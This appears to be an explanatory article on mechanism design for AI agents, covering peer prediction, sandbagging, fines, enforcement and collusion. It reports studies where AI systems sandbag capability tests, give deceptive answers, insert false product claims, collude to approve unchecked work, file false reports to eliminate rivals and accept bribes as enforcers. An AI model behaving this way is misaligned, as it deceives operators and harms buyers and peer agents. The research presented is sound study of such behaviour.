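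An operator that relies on fines needs evidence of what agents did and must know an upper limit on what they could gain by cheating. The $160 limit on the shared processor would be far too low if C wanted the processor in order to steal another agent's data. A fine does not deter an agent that cares nothing about money, though the threat of losing access to the processor might.

### Unknown aims and abilities

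Developers of AI agents often don't know exactly what their systems want or what they can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) includes both in an agent's type. The operator asks an agent for its type, recommends an action and attaches rewards to actions. The agent's answer can be any behaviour the operator can respond to, such as a score in a test before release.

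In this model, agents can hide capabilities they have but cannot fake ones they lack. For example, a strong chess program can pass as a weak one by losing on purpose, but not the reverse. The revelation principle still holds, but because agents act as well as report their types, the direct mechanism must also recommend an action to each type. Its rewards must make it best for agents to report honestly and then follow the recommendation.

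The designer must deter agents from combining lies with disobedience, as well as from doing either alone. Suppose weak agents can do only routine jobs, while strong ones can also do hard jobs and copy confidential data, which is worth $40 to them. The operator pays $50 for a hard job and watches agents that say they are strong closely enough to stop any copying. It pays a flat $30 to agents that say they are weak, and does not watch them. A strong agent earns $50 if it is honest and obedient, $30 if it claims to be weak and does routine work, and nothing if it admits to being strong and tries to copy data. But if it claims to be weak and then copies data, it gets $70.

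Bergemann and colleagues also work out which behaviour an operator can induce with rewards that depend on an agent's report and action. They use a test they call *nested cyclical monotonicity* to check whether an agent could gain overall by swapping the actions meant for different situations.

For example, suppose an agent tests software, and the operator wants it to release the software after a pass and hold it back after a fail. If releasing is worth 4 to the agent after a pass and 3 after a fail, and holding back is worth nothing, a bonus of 3.5 for holding back produces the right action in both cases. If releasing is instead worth 3 after a pass and 4 after a fail, no bonus works, because one large enough to stop a bad release also stops a good one. The test above shows this without trying every bonus. The intended actions are worth 3 to the agent in total (3 for releasing after a pass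 and 0 for holding back after a fail), while the swapped actions are worth 4. Each total covers one release and one hold, so rewards add the same amount to both and cannot change which is larger.

With more situations, the test covers every circle of swaps. It is "nested" because it also applies to reports, so types must not be able to gain in total by exchanging reports in a circle, even if each then disobeys in whatever way suits it best. Only exchanges that agents can carry out count, which rules out any circle where a weak agent has to pass as a strong one. A computer can quickly check whether rewards can produce a given pattern of behaviour, but finding the best pattern may be much harder.

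### When capable agents pretend to be weak

Developers test an AI system's abilities to decide how much freedom to give it, so a capable system may have a reason to underperform. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Bergemann and colleagues study it with a model that can be illustrated by jobs of different lengths.

Suppose the right length for a job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 hours, and only the agent learns it. The operator's loss is the square of the difference between the right length and the actual length. An agent with a bias of 10 hours wants to run every job 10 hours too long. Weak agents can keep a job going for at most 80 hours, and strong agents for at most 100. The operator's only control is a time limit.

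If the operator knew an agent's bias, the best limit would be 100 hours minus the bias. With a bias of 40 hours, a limit of 60 hours takes effect when the right length is between 20 and 100 hours, and 60 is the middle of that range.

Suppose strong agents have a bias of 10 hours and weak ones a bias of 40. The best limits are then 90 hours for strong agents and 60 for weak ones. A strong agent gains by showing its ability, because it then gets the higher limit, and a weak agent cannot pass the strong agent's test. The operator therefore does as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias.

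With the biases reversed, the operator would like to limit strong agents to 60 hours and let weak ones run for their full 80, but a strong agent would then fail the test on purpose. If the two kinds are equally common, the operator can do no better than a single limit of about 71 hours, so the test is useless. In general, when bias rises with capability, a single limit does as well as any set of limits based on test scores.

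This example assumes the operator knows how bias varies with capability. An operator that wrongly believed more capable agents were less biased would give the most freedom to the agents that abuse it most. The test must also be impossible to fake, but a weak agent might be able to fake it if it has seen the questions in training.

The negative result also depends on the assumption that the operator can offer agents only freedom. If the operator could also pay a bonus for proven ability, which weak agents could not claim, a large enough bonus would persuade strong agents to accept a tighter limit.

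When all agents are equally capable and any of them can pass as any other, a single limit is again best, provided no agent's bias is too large. The operator then needs to know only the average squared bias. Bergemann and colleagues use this case to study the value of making an AI system's bias more predictable without changing its average. In the job example, more predictability reduces the operator's loss if the average bias is small, but can increase it if the average is above about 33 hours. This is because a wider spread would include some agents with little bias, while the limit would restrain the rest.

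### Scoring agents against one another

With several agents, the operator can also use what each believes about the others. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if different types have different beliefs, and rewards are free and unlimited, the operator can get the agents to do anything they are able to do. The idea comes from Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean's 1988 work on auctions.

Suppose two agents check a software update that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, both see a green light. If it is unsafe, one of them, chosen at random, sees red and the other sees green. Both agents want the update installed whatever they see, but the operator wants it installed only if it is safe. The operator gives each agent points that depend on both agents' reports.

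| | Other agent reports green | Other agent reports red |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports green** | 7 | 1 |
| **Agent reports red** | 9 | −9 |

An agent that sees green believes there is a two in three chance that the other agent also saw green. If the other agent is honest, the first expects 5 points from an honest report and 3 from a lie. An agent that sees red knows the other saw green, so it gets 9 points for honesty and 7 for lying. The operator also cancels the agents' benefit from installing the update and imposes an unlimited penalty on any action the operator did not recommend.

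The operator has to know what each type believes and wants in order to calculate these rewards. The rewards may also have to be very large. If an agent could gain $10 by lying, each point would have to be worth $5, so an agent that reported red would gain or lose $45 depending on the other's report. If the two types' beliefs differed by only one percentage point, at 50 and 51 per cent, the same $10 gain would require payments that vary by $2,000. A developer training its own models can set such rewards at no cost because they are only numbers in a program, but a platform that deals with other people's agents would have to pay real money.

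*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) finds that scores of this kind can deter large lies but may not deter small ones when types vary continuously. If an agent makes its lie ten times smaller, its gain typically falls to a tenth but its loss in points falls to a hundredth, so a small enough lie can still benefit the agent.

Bergemann and colleagues show only that honesty is one equilibrium. In the example, the first agent could report green and the second red, whatever they see. Neither could gain by changing its report, and the operator would never install the update.

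### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* uses a similar idea when nobody can check the truth. It rewards an agent for how well its report predicts another agent's report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 to get honest product reviews.

Suppose two agents inspect product listings, and each finds a false claim in 10 per cent of them. When one finds a false claim, there is a 40 per cent chance that the other does too. If the operator simply paid for agreement, an agent that found a false claim would do better to hide it, since the other would probably report nothing. Peer prediction can instead pay the logarithm of

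(chance of the other's report, given this report) ÷ (chance of the other's report beforehand).

If both agents report a false claim, each earns log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. If the other agent is honest, an agent that finds a false claim expects about 0.31 from reporting it and about −0.14 from hiding it.

But the agents could also report that every listing contains a false claim, without checking any. Each would then earn 1.39 every time, compared with an average of about 0.04 for honest work, and neither would gain by changing its report alone. Economists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*, because the reports do not depend on what the agents saw. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes this weakness and also that the agents' observations must be statistically related. If they are not, one agent's honest report does not help predict the other's.

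Comparing agents over many tasks can make uninformative reports worthless. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, applied such a method to language models that judged whether another model's answers were correct. For each pair of judges, the operator calculates

(times both said correct × times both said wrong) − (times only the first said correct × times only the second said correct).

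*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) describes a payment rule that doesn't require the operator to know the agents' beliefs. For two judges who mark each task "correct" or "incorrect", the rule multiplies the number of tasks both mark correct by the number both mark incorrect, then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. It does this for each half of the tasks and multiplies the two results. A judge that always says "correct" makes both products zero and earns nothing, whatever the other judges do. However, a judge that reversed every verdict would earn as much as an honest one, because the result would change sign in both halves. The proof also assumes that agents treat all tasks alike, which the paper describes as reasonable if each agent receives the tasks in a random order.

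Chen and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy by more than 10 per cent over existing methods on several standard tests. This result is stronger evidence that the method combines honest judgements well than that it deters lying, because the judges had no separate motive to lie and the method kept their behaviour close to an honest starting point.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) ran a harder test in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers that scored well under peer prediction, without telling it which were correct. The retrained model regained most of its lost accuracy. Peer prediction worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly, even though the "expert"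 model that estimated the probabilities had only 135 million.

Weak experts worked well because they could not solve the problems themselves. They had to rely on one agent's answer to predict another's, so honest answers made their predictions much better and misleading ones made them much worse. Using an expert to supply the probabilities also helps against uninformative equilibria. If every agent always gave the same answer, an expert that knew this would already predict it perfectly, and the agents would earn nothing.

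The method was less reliable elsewhere. Its scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics but negatively in general knowledge. In one experiment with four agents and a larger expert, deceptive agents outscored honest ones once they made up at least half the group. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that all agents start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. They prove that the result still holds approximately without this assumption if the pool of agents and experts is large and varied enough.

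Agents can also collapse into identical answers during training. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) used a related method, the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which asks for both an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. In one training group, every answer became the same, but the predictions were still that answers would differ, so the method gave the group high rewards for answers that carried no information.

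People may not respond to these payments as intended either. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an online experiment in which people told the truth more often for fixed pay than for peer-prediction payments. But telling the truth took little effort, and nobody had told the participants that it was an equilibrium.

Newer mechanisms require the operator to know less or let it check more. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reward agents for ranking pairs of items in the same order as another agent. This works even if the operator doesn't know the agents' attitudes to risk. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines scores with occasional direct checks. Access to evidence can matter more than the reward. In Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), AI agents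 had been approving each other's unchecked work, but went back to rejecting nearly all faulty work when they were given the full logs.

### Rules that assume less

*Robust mechanism design* looks for rules that work even if the designer is wrong about agents' beliefs, preferences or abilities. Bergemann and Morris showed in 2005 that in many settings, if a rule makes honesty an equilibrium whatever the agents believe, it must also make honesty best for each agent whatever the others' types are, as long as the others report honestly. When each agent knows its own values, this makes honesty a dominant strategy. A second-price auction meets this standard, but a peer score built from the agents' exact beliefs does not.

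Other robust rules work even when the operator doesn't know everything an agent can do. Suppose the operator knows one way for an agent to do a job, which produces $100 of value and costs the agent $25, but the agent may know other ways. If the agent receives half of the value it produces, the known method leaves it with $25, so it will use another method only if that leaves it with at least as much. The agent's half must then be worth at least $25, and the operator's half is worth the same. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that no other payment scheme gives the operator a better guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the value produced, and does not protect the operator from an agent that wants something other than its share.

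Bergemann and colleagues give a robust scheme for a weak AI monitor that can see a stronger agent's bias but may be biased itself. The monitor reports the bias, and the operator sets a reward that cancels it. If the report is wrong, the reward also gives the stronger agent an incentive to take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes. The operator needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's own bias. However, if the monitor honestly misjudges the agent's bias by 5 per cent of the range of possible situations, the agent takes the extreme action 5 per cent of the time.

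The economics blog Knowledge Problem objects that the operator in this theory fixes its beliefs and rules once, whereas real institutions can revise theirs. It describes a year-long trial in which household devices bid for electricity and the price adjusted to keep demand within the network's capacity. Peak demand fell by 15 to 17 per cent, and no central controller had to know how much each household valued its heating.

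### Penalties based on complaints

Deterrence can also work with less information than a full audit provides. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace whose AI merchants wrote their own product listings. The platform could not check claims such as whether a product was waterproof, and saw only how many buyers complained. Some misled buyers never complained, and some satisfied ones complained by mistake.

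When the merchants were under pressure to beat their rivals, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims they added were false, even though they had been told to list only genuine features. That figure may overstate how readily agents ignore such instructions, because one version of the competitive prompt also told them to "ignore generic disclaimers". But none of six wordings of the honesty instruction worked reliably across the four models tested.

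Yang and colleagues' penalty reduces a merchant's reputation, and with it the merchant's sales, by

P = c(1 + λr) max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the merchant's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The threshold τ protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, about 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complained and τ was 7.5 per cent, so an honest merchant normally lost nothing.

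The term λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants. Buyers examine their claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. With λ at 3.6, the penalty for each complaint above the threshold is 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with no reputation. If 17.5 per cent of buyers complain, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28c.

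The platform can estimate τ from the merchants with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group. If most merchants lie, as they did here without a penalty, a careless estimate could set the threshold too high to penalise them. The platform cannot estimate λ from complaints, because it never learns which buyers were misled but stayed silent. It has to assume a value or, as Yang and colleagues suggest for future work, estimate one from audits.

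Honest merchants kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty and 89 per cent when the researchers removed the threshold. With all four models, the scheme also gave buyers and honest merchants the best overall result of any policy tested. A merchant told to keep its complaints just below the threshold misjudged it and lost reputation. A merchant that calculated perfectly could still lie a little without penalty. The scheme would fail if misled buyers complained hardly more often than satisfied ones.

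The penalty protected buyers partly by reducing the sales of dishonest merchants, but on its own it barely changed what merchants wrote. Merchants became much more honest only when software added a note after each fall in reputation, telling the merchant that its last change was hurting its sales and that it should reverse that change. A version that kept reminding the merchant cut false claims by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A neutral note at the same times had almost no effect.

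Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. The note never mentioned honesty, but it told merchants what to do, and no group received the same note without a penalty, so the experiment cannot fully separate self-interest from obedience. A platform also cannot normally add notes to the instructions of agents it doesn't own. It would have to rely on the owners to add them, or on the agents being able to work out for themselves why their sales fell.

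## Who keeps the enforcers and the operator honest?

The marketplace penalty worked only because some misled buyers complained and the platform applied its formula faithfully. An institution cannot count on either, because enforcing rules usually requires the enforcer to give something up, and anyone with the power to punish can abuse it.

A standard experiment shows why agents may leave enforcement to others. Four players, A, B, C and D, each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so it earns the group 1.6 tokens but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. If D keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, D ends up with 44 and the others with 24. The players can then spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent takes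 three from the target.

A can spend 4 tokens to cancel D's gain of 12. If D then contributes in the next round, A, B and C each gain 8 tokens, but only A has paid. Each would rather leave the punishment to another, and if all three do, nobody punishes D. Economists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*, because players who contribute can still free-ride on those who punish. In the last round, or among strangers who will never meet again, A gets nothing back for its 4 tokens.

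The problem also arises in evolutionary models, where successful strategies spread. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) includes players that contribute and pay to fine every defector in their group. Players that contribute but never fine anyone avoid that expense, so they can displace the punishers.

People often punish even when they cannot benefit. In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody met the same player twice. Many participants still paid to punish low contributors, and contributions were much higher than in games without punishment. But people sometimes punish the wrong players. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported on the same kind of game in 16 cities. In some, such as Athens and Muscat, people often punished players who had contributed more than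 the punisher. Punishment raised cooperation less where this *antisocial punishment* was common.

### Will language models pay to punish?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had language models choose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that allowed neither. Seven copies of a model made this choice in each of 15 rounds, then decided how much of their 20 tokens to contribute. Nobody told them to cooperate or compete.

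The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. People in the 2006 experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3. One reasoning model, o1-mini, chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time. Its output gave the reason that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff where nobody could punish it.

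Models also enforced cooperation differently from people, who gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Rewards leave the group with more tokens, because a reward only moves a token between players while a punishment destroys four. But the conventional models had almost no free riders to punish, so their results are little evidence of whether they would spend tokens to stop a determined one.

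These tests ran from January to March 2025, and two of the results for reasoning models each come from a single run. Later studies have tested newer models on related games. In one of them, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated far more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. A model that always free-rode would have treated both alike, so the 2025 result may not describe current reasoning models.

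Some models punish readily without improving cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the four-player game with small open models. The option to punish reduced final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53 per cent of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Small changes in how the researcher presented the games sometimes changed behaviour greatly, so these results may not carry over to larger models.

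Agents that write their own rules may prefer to leave punishment to somebody else. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), AI agents discussed rules for their group in 30 runs and never proposed that members use their own resources to punish one another. Every penalty they suggested was for an overseer or the simulation software to apply. This fits the second-order problem, although the agents may have copied how human organisations work.

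### Paying agents to check

If agents will not enforce the rules for free, the institution can pay them. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this at no cost to the operator and without fines, which agents might escape by leaving and rejoining under another name.

Suppose agents post on a shared website that bans some content. Posting costs one token. When an agent submits a post, all agents with fewer than a set number of tokens volunteer to check it, and the system picks one at random. If the checker finds a violation, the system discards the post and the checker earns a reward. If one post in five breaks the rules, the reward is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. Agents check because they need tokens to post, and they gain nothing by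 pretending to check because they earn tokens only for violations they find.

The number of tokens has to stay constant. If agents had too many, none would need to check, and if they had too few, they often could not afford to post. An agent that posts therefore pays its token to another agent chosen at random, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the checker's reward.

If agents break the rules only by accident, this system checks every post and lets no violation through. Deliberate violations are harder to stop, for the same reason as in the inspection game. If checks caught every bad post, agents would submit none, and checkers would earn nothing and stop checking. Alechina and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement is therefore impossible in equilibrium, but that the designer can make violations arbitrarily rare.

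Suppose a bad post is worth twice as much to its author as a good one. If the system checks half of all posts, both kinds are worth the same on average. The designer chooses a tolerable share of bad posts, say 5 per cent, and sets the reward for catching one at 20 tokens. If the share rises to 10 per cent, the system checks three posts in four, which makes a bad post worth half as much as a good one. If it falls to 2.5 per cent, the system stops checking until bad posts become more common. The system needs a few violations because checkers would otherwise have no income.

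The design depends on strong assumptions. Every check must find any violation, and the checker must be able to prove it with almost no effort, so that false accusations bring no reward. The agents must also be patient and numerous. In simulations, the distribution of tokens was stable with 1,000 agents and moderately stable with 100. Even under these assumptions, the design has another equilibrium in which nobody checks anything.

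### False reports against rivals

When accusations are hard to prove, agents can misuse reports against rivals. In the experiments by Ye and Steinhardt, where any report removed its target, agents competed in three simulated settings, in which they advertised products on social media, ran rival chatbots, or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents were copies of a language model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure computer code. This training had nothing to do with reporting, and nobody told these agents to misuse reports. Yet some wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting rivals to get rid of them, and one wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition".

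In the advertising and chatbot settings, false reports removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing simulation, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Honest advertisers take customers from their rivals too, so removing either kind helps those rivals. In the lake, overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so an agent gains most by reporting real offenders. As with worker policing in honeybees, enforcement was more honest where enforcers benefited from stopping the actual offence. The exception was agents that the researchers had told to win at all costs, which made so many false reports that most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

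Ye and Steinhardt then tried several repairs, starting with having a small language model check each report before any agent was removed. This helped, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another. Removing agents that filed false reports deterred this, but also punished honest agents for occasional mistakes.

Their most consistent repair gives each agent a reliability score,

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)),

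where v is the number of its reports that passed the check and f the number that failed. Each new failure counts for more than the last. A new agent starts at 2/3, drops to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two. Reports add the reporter's score to a running total for the accused agent, and the system checks the accused only when this total reaches 2/3. A new agent's report is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with one false report needs support from others. It must make six valid reports to get back to 2/3, or 18 if it has made two false ones.

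The escalating penalty limits how many false reports an agent can hide among true ones. If true and false reports counted equally, an agent could make 100 false reports out of 300 and keep its score at 2/3 or above. With the escalating penalty, it could make only nine.

The table shows how well each method separated honest agents from offenders trained on bad advice and insecure code. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

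| Method | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The escalating penalty roughly doubled the original scores in advertising and chatbots. It came first or second in 11 of 12 tests, which also included agents with aggressive instructions. When the researchers told agents to use reports against rivals, removing false reporters worked better, because those agents made so many false reports. A designer who doesn't know what kind of agents to expect has reason to prefer the escalating penalty, since it was more consistent. But all the repairs rely on the checking model, and the experiments did not include agents that tried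 to deceive it.

### Bribing the enforcer

An institution can prevent rivals from removing one another by giving only one agent the power to punish, but that agent may accept bribes. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, tested this with groups of five AI agents that contributed to a common pot for 15 rounds. Each group had a leader who could fine the other members. In some games, members could also pay the leader privately.

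When GPT-5.6 Luna played every role and the leader had no instructions about the group's earnings, the leader fined free riders 7.7 points on average if they offered it nothing, but only 1.8 if they offered a payment. Free riding gained an agent between 3 and 7 points a round, depending on the game, so only the higher fine was enough to deter it. Leaders told to put the group's earnings first also fined less when offered a payment, an average of 0.7 points instead of 2.3. Allowing payments reduced the group's earnings by 8.4 per cent under leaders without this instruction and by 5.5 per cent under leaders with it.

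Claude Haiku 5.5 agents almost never offered bribes, but their leaders often punished poorly. When leaders had no group instructions, allowing payments led to larger fines, lower contributions and an 11.5 per cent fall in earnings. An honest enforcer can still do harm if it misjudges penalties.

Members might control a leader by voting it out. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds elections to a similar game. Baltaji and Varshney report that leaders who earned a wage for holding office made private deals with voters, but that publishing the group's results made leaders keep their promises.

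### When the operator lies

Strategy-proof rules need nobody to punish cheats, but they need an operator that follows them. Suppose A bids $10 for the processor slot and B bids $7 in a second-price auction. A should pay $7. But the operator can see the sealed bids, so it can invent a bid of $9.90 and charge A that amount. A cannot detect the lie, because a real bid of $9.90 would have had the same effect. If A expects this, it expects to pay roughly what it bids, so bidding what the slot is worth to it is no longer its best move.

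Max-min sharing has a similar weakness. On a night when A needs only two of its four hours, the operator could tell B and C that A needed all four and sell the spare two hours to an outsider. B and C would still have no reason to lie about their needs, but each would lose an hour.

A dishonest auctioneer can do less damage than a dishonest enforcer. Bidder A never pays more than it bid, so an invented bid can take away its $3 gain but cannot leave it worse off than if it had stayed out. An enforcer can fine or remove an agent that has done nothing wrong. Letting an operator keep the fines gives it a reason to audit, but also to convict innocent agents.

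In 2020 the economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li defined a mechanism as *credible* if the operator cannot gain by breaking the rules in ways that no single agent could detect. They studied auctions that would raise the most revenue if run honestly, assuming that the operator wants as much revenue as possible and communicates with each bidder privately. Among these auctions, the only credible sealed-bid one is that in which the winner pays its own bid, but that auction is not strategy-proof. The only one that is both credible and strategy-proof is that in which the price rises until a single bidder remains.

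The rising price works because the operator never learns how much the winner would have paid. Suppose each agent's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $12, so the best starting price is $6. B drops out at $7. The operator could pretend that B is still bidding, but it knows only that A's value is somewhere between $7 and $12. If it pushes the price to $8, there is a one in five chance that A drops out too and the slot goes unsold. The operator would then earn $6.40 on average instead of a certain $7, so it does better by stopping honestly. In the sealed-bid auction, the operator faced no such risk because it could see A's bid of $10.

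### Public records

Cryptography can make sealed second-price auctions credible too. Each agent publishes a *commitment*, a scrambled version of its bid that nobody can read and the agent cannot change. After the deadline, agents reveal their bids, and anyone can check them against the commitments and calculate the price. This prevents the operator from inventing a bid after seeing A's. The operator could still enter many fake bids in advance and reveal only the most useful one, so Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg proposed in 2020 that bidders lose a deposit if they fail to reveal a bid. They proved that such an auction can be credible, strategy-proof and as profitable as possible, under certain conditions on how bidders' values are distributed.

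Agents can also take over much of the operator's work. In the token system designed by Alechina and colleagues, they can choose checkers by running a lottery among themselves, using an algorithm that gives none of them a reason to cheat. They can also use a lottery to decide whether to check a post. To check three posts in four, for example, four agents draw lots and skip the check only if one particular agent wins. In the inspection game, an operator could use a public lottery to prove that it was keeping to its announced audit rate.

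Every agent in this system keeps a record of how many tokens each agent has, and the system stops if the records disagree. No agent can profit by falsifying its record, but a malicious one can do so to stop the system. Alechina and colleagues suggest preventing this with established methods for reaching agreement among computers when some are unreliable. Without cryptography, these methods work as long as fewer than a third of the agents are malicious.

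Public records are less useful if nobody can act on them. Baltaji and Varshney repeated their games with every contribution, fine and offer to the leader made public. They also added a member that never contributed and offered the leader one point each round. In GPT-5.6 Luna groups with this member, publishing the records reduced earnings by a further 15 per cent under leaders without group instructions. It made no significant difference under leaders told to put the group first. The other members offered the leader at least nine times as much as they had without the records. They could see that bribery worked, but they had no power to replace the leader or reverse its decisions.

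## What happens when agents collude or use several identities?

A strategy-proof rule guarantees that no agent can gain by lying alone, under a single name. The guarantee does not cover two agents that lie together or one agent that signs up twice.

### Two losers that win together

Suppose the operator sells two processor slots through the VCG mechanism, which charges each winner for the loss it causes the others. A has one long job and values the pair at $10 and a single slot at nothing. B and C each want one slot and value it at $2. If all three are honest, A gets both slots and pays $4, the value that B and C would have got from them.

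Now suppose B and C each bid $10. Their bids total $20, so each wins a slot. Without B, the others could have got at most $10, whether the slots went to A or one of them went to C. With B, C still gets a slot it claims is worth $10. B therefore seems to take nothing from the others, so it pays nothing. The same is true of C. Each gains $2, the operator collects nothing, and the slots produce only $4 of value instead of the $10 they are worth to A.

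B could not have done this alone, because if B bids $10 while C honestly bids $2, B wins a slot but pays $8 for it. But once both have agreed to bid $10, neither can gain by backing out, so the agreement needs no enforcement.

*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) gives a version of this example with radio spectrum licences worth billions of dollars, and lists the weakness among the reasons why sellers rarely use VCG. The weakness arises here because A wants only the pair. If A would pay $5 for either slot alone, B and C would each have to pay $5 for a slot worth $2 to them. Losing bidders can never gain this way if every bidder treats the items as substitutes.

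Winners can still collude. In the single-slot auction, where A, B and C value the slot at $10, $7 and $4, A could pay B $1 not to bid. A would then pay C's $4 instead of B's $7, saving $2 after the bribe. *Bidder collusion* (2006) calls such agreements "probably the most serious practical threat to revenue" in auctions.

The second-price rule makes this agreement easy to keep. A still bids $10, so B gains nothing by breaking its promise. If the winner paid its own bid, A would have to bid just over $4 to profit from the deal, and B could then bid $5 and take the slot. Auctions with openly rising prices are especially vulnerable to collusion, because bidders can signal to one another and immediately punish anyone who breaks the agreement. But rising prices also gave bidders the best protection from a dishonest operator, so a designer may have to choose which threat to guard against.

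### One agent under several names

One agent can act as both B and C. Suppose D replaces them and values each slot at $2 and the pair at $4. D loses to A if it bids under its own name, but if it registers as two agents that each bid $10 for one slot, it wins both and pays nothing. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) describes such *false-name bids* as a restricted form of collusion that is easier to do online, since a new email address costs almost nothing.

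False names can also help an agent that would have won honestly. In one example, a bidder values each of two items at $7, while its rival values the pair at $12 and neither item alone. The bidder pays $12 for both items if it uses one name, but $10 if it uses two, $5 under each.

Max-min sharing has the same weakness. When A, B and C needed two, five and eight hours of the twelve available, C got five. If C registers as four agents that each need two hours, each of the six agents gets two hours. C then gets all eight hours it needs, and B's share falls from five hours to two.

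### What protection costs

A mechanism is *group-strategy-proof* if no group of agents can lie in a way that benefits one member without hurting another. It is *false-name-proof* if reporting honestly under a single name is a dominant strategy even for agents that could use several. Yokoo and colleagues show with two examples that neither property implies the other.

In the first example, B values one item at $10, another at $9 and the pair at $18, while C has the same values with the two items swapped. Under VCG, each wins its favourite and pays $8. Neither gains by using false names, but if both pretend to want only their favourite, both pay nothing. In the second example, the operator sets a price and draws the winner at random from the agents willing to pay it. Agents cannot profit by lying as a group, but an agent that enters under three names gets three tickets in the draw instead of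 one.

That lottery stops being safe once agents can pay one another. If the price is $6, A and B each have an even chance of winning, and A would pay B to withdraw. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, studied agents whose type is a single number, such as the value of one item. They found that to prevent any group from raising its combined gain by colluding, the operator must essentially offer each agent a take-it-or-leave-it price set in advance. The operator therefore has to guess the price without learning anything from bids. If it sells access to a data set for $6, C goes without even though serving C would cost nothing, and if it charges $11, nobody buys.

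Protection against false names also has a drawback. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction of several items can always give them to the agents that value them most. Suppose A values a pair of slots at $12, and B and C each value one slot at $7. An efficient auction gives the slots to B and C. B would still win if it reported just over $5, so an auction that makes honesty dominant cannot charge B more than about $5, and the same is true of C. If A's only rival were a single agent that valued each slot at $7, that agent could pose as both B and C and pay about $10, so the auction must not charge it more than about $10 under its own name. An agent that values each slot at only $5.50 could then win both for about $10 by claiming to value each at $7, even though A values the pair more.

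The simplest false-name-proof auction sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two slots are for sale, and A values the pair at $8 while B and C each value one slot at $7. A gets both, which produces $8 of value when $14 was possible. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) reports that, under certain conditions, no false-name-proof auction does much better in the worst case. The problem is worse in voting, where the best false-name-proof rule for two options is to adopt an option if everybody votes for it and otherwise to toss a coin, even if the vote is 100 to 1.

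Outcomes may be less bad in practice. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) reports that if each extra item is worth less to a bidder the more items it already has, VCG stays within a constant factor of the best total value, even when bidders use false names.

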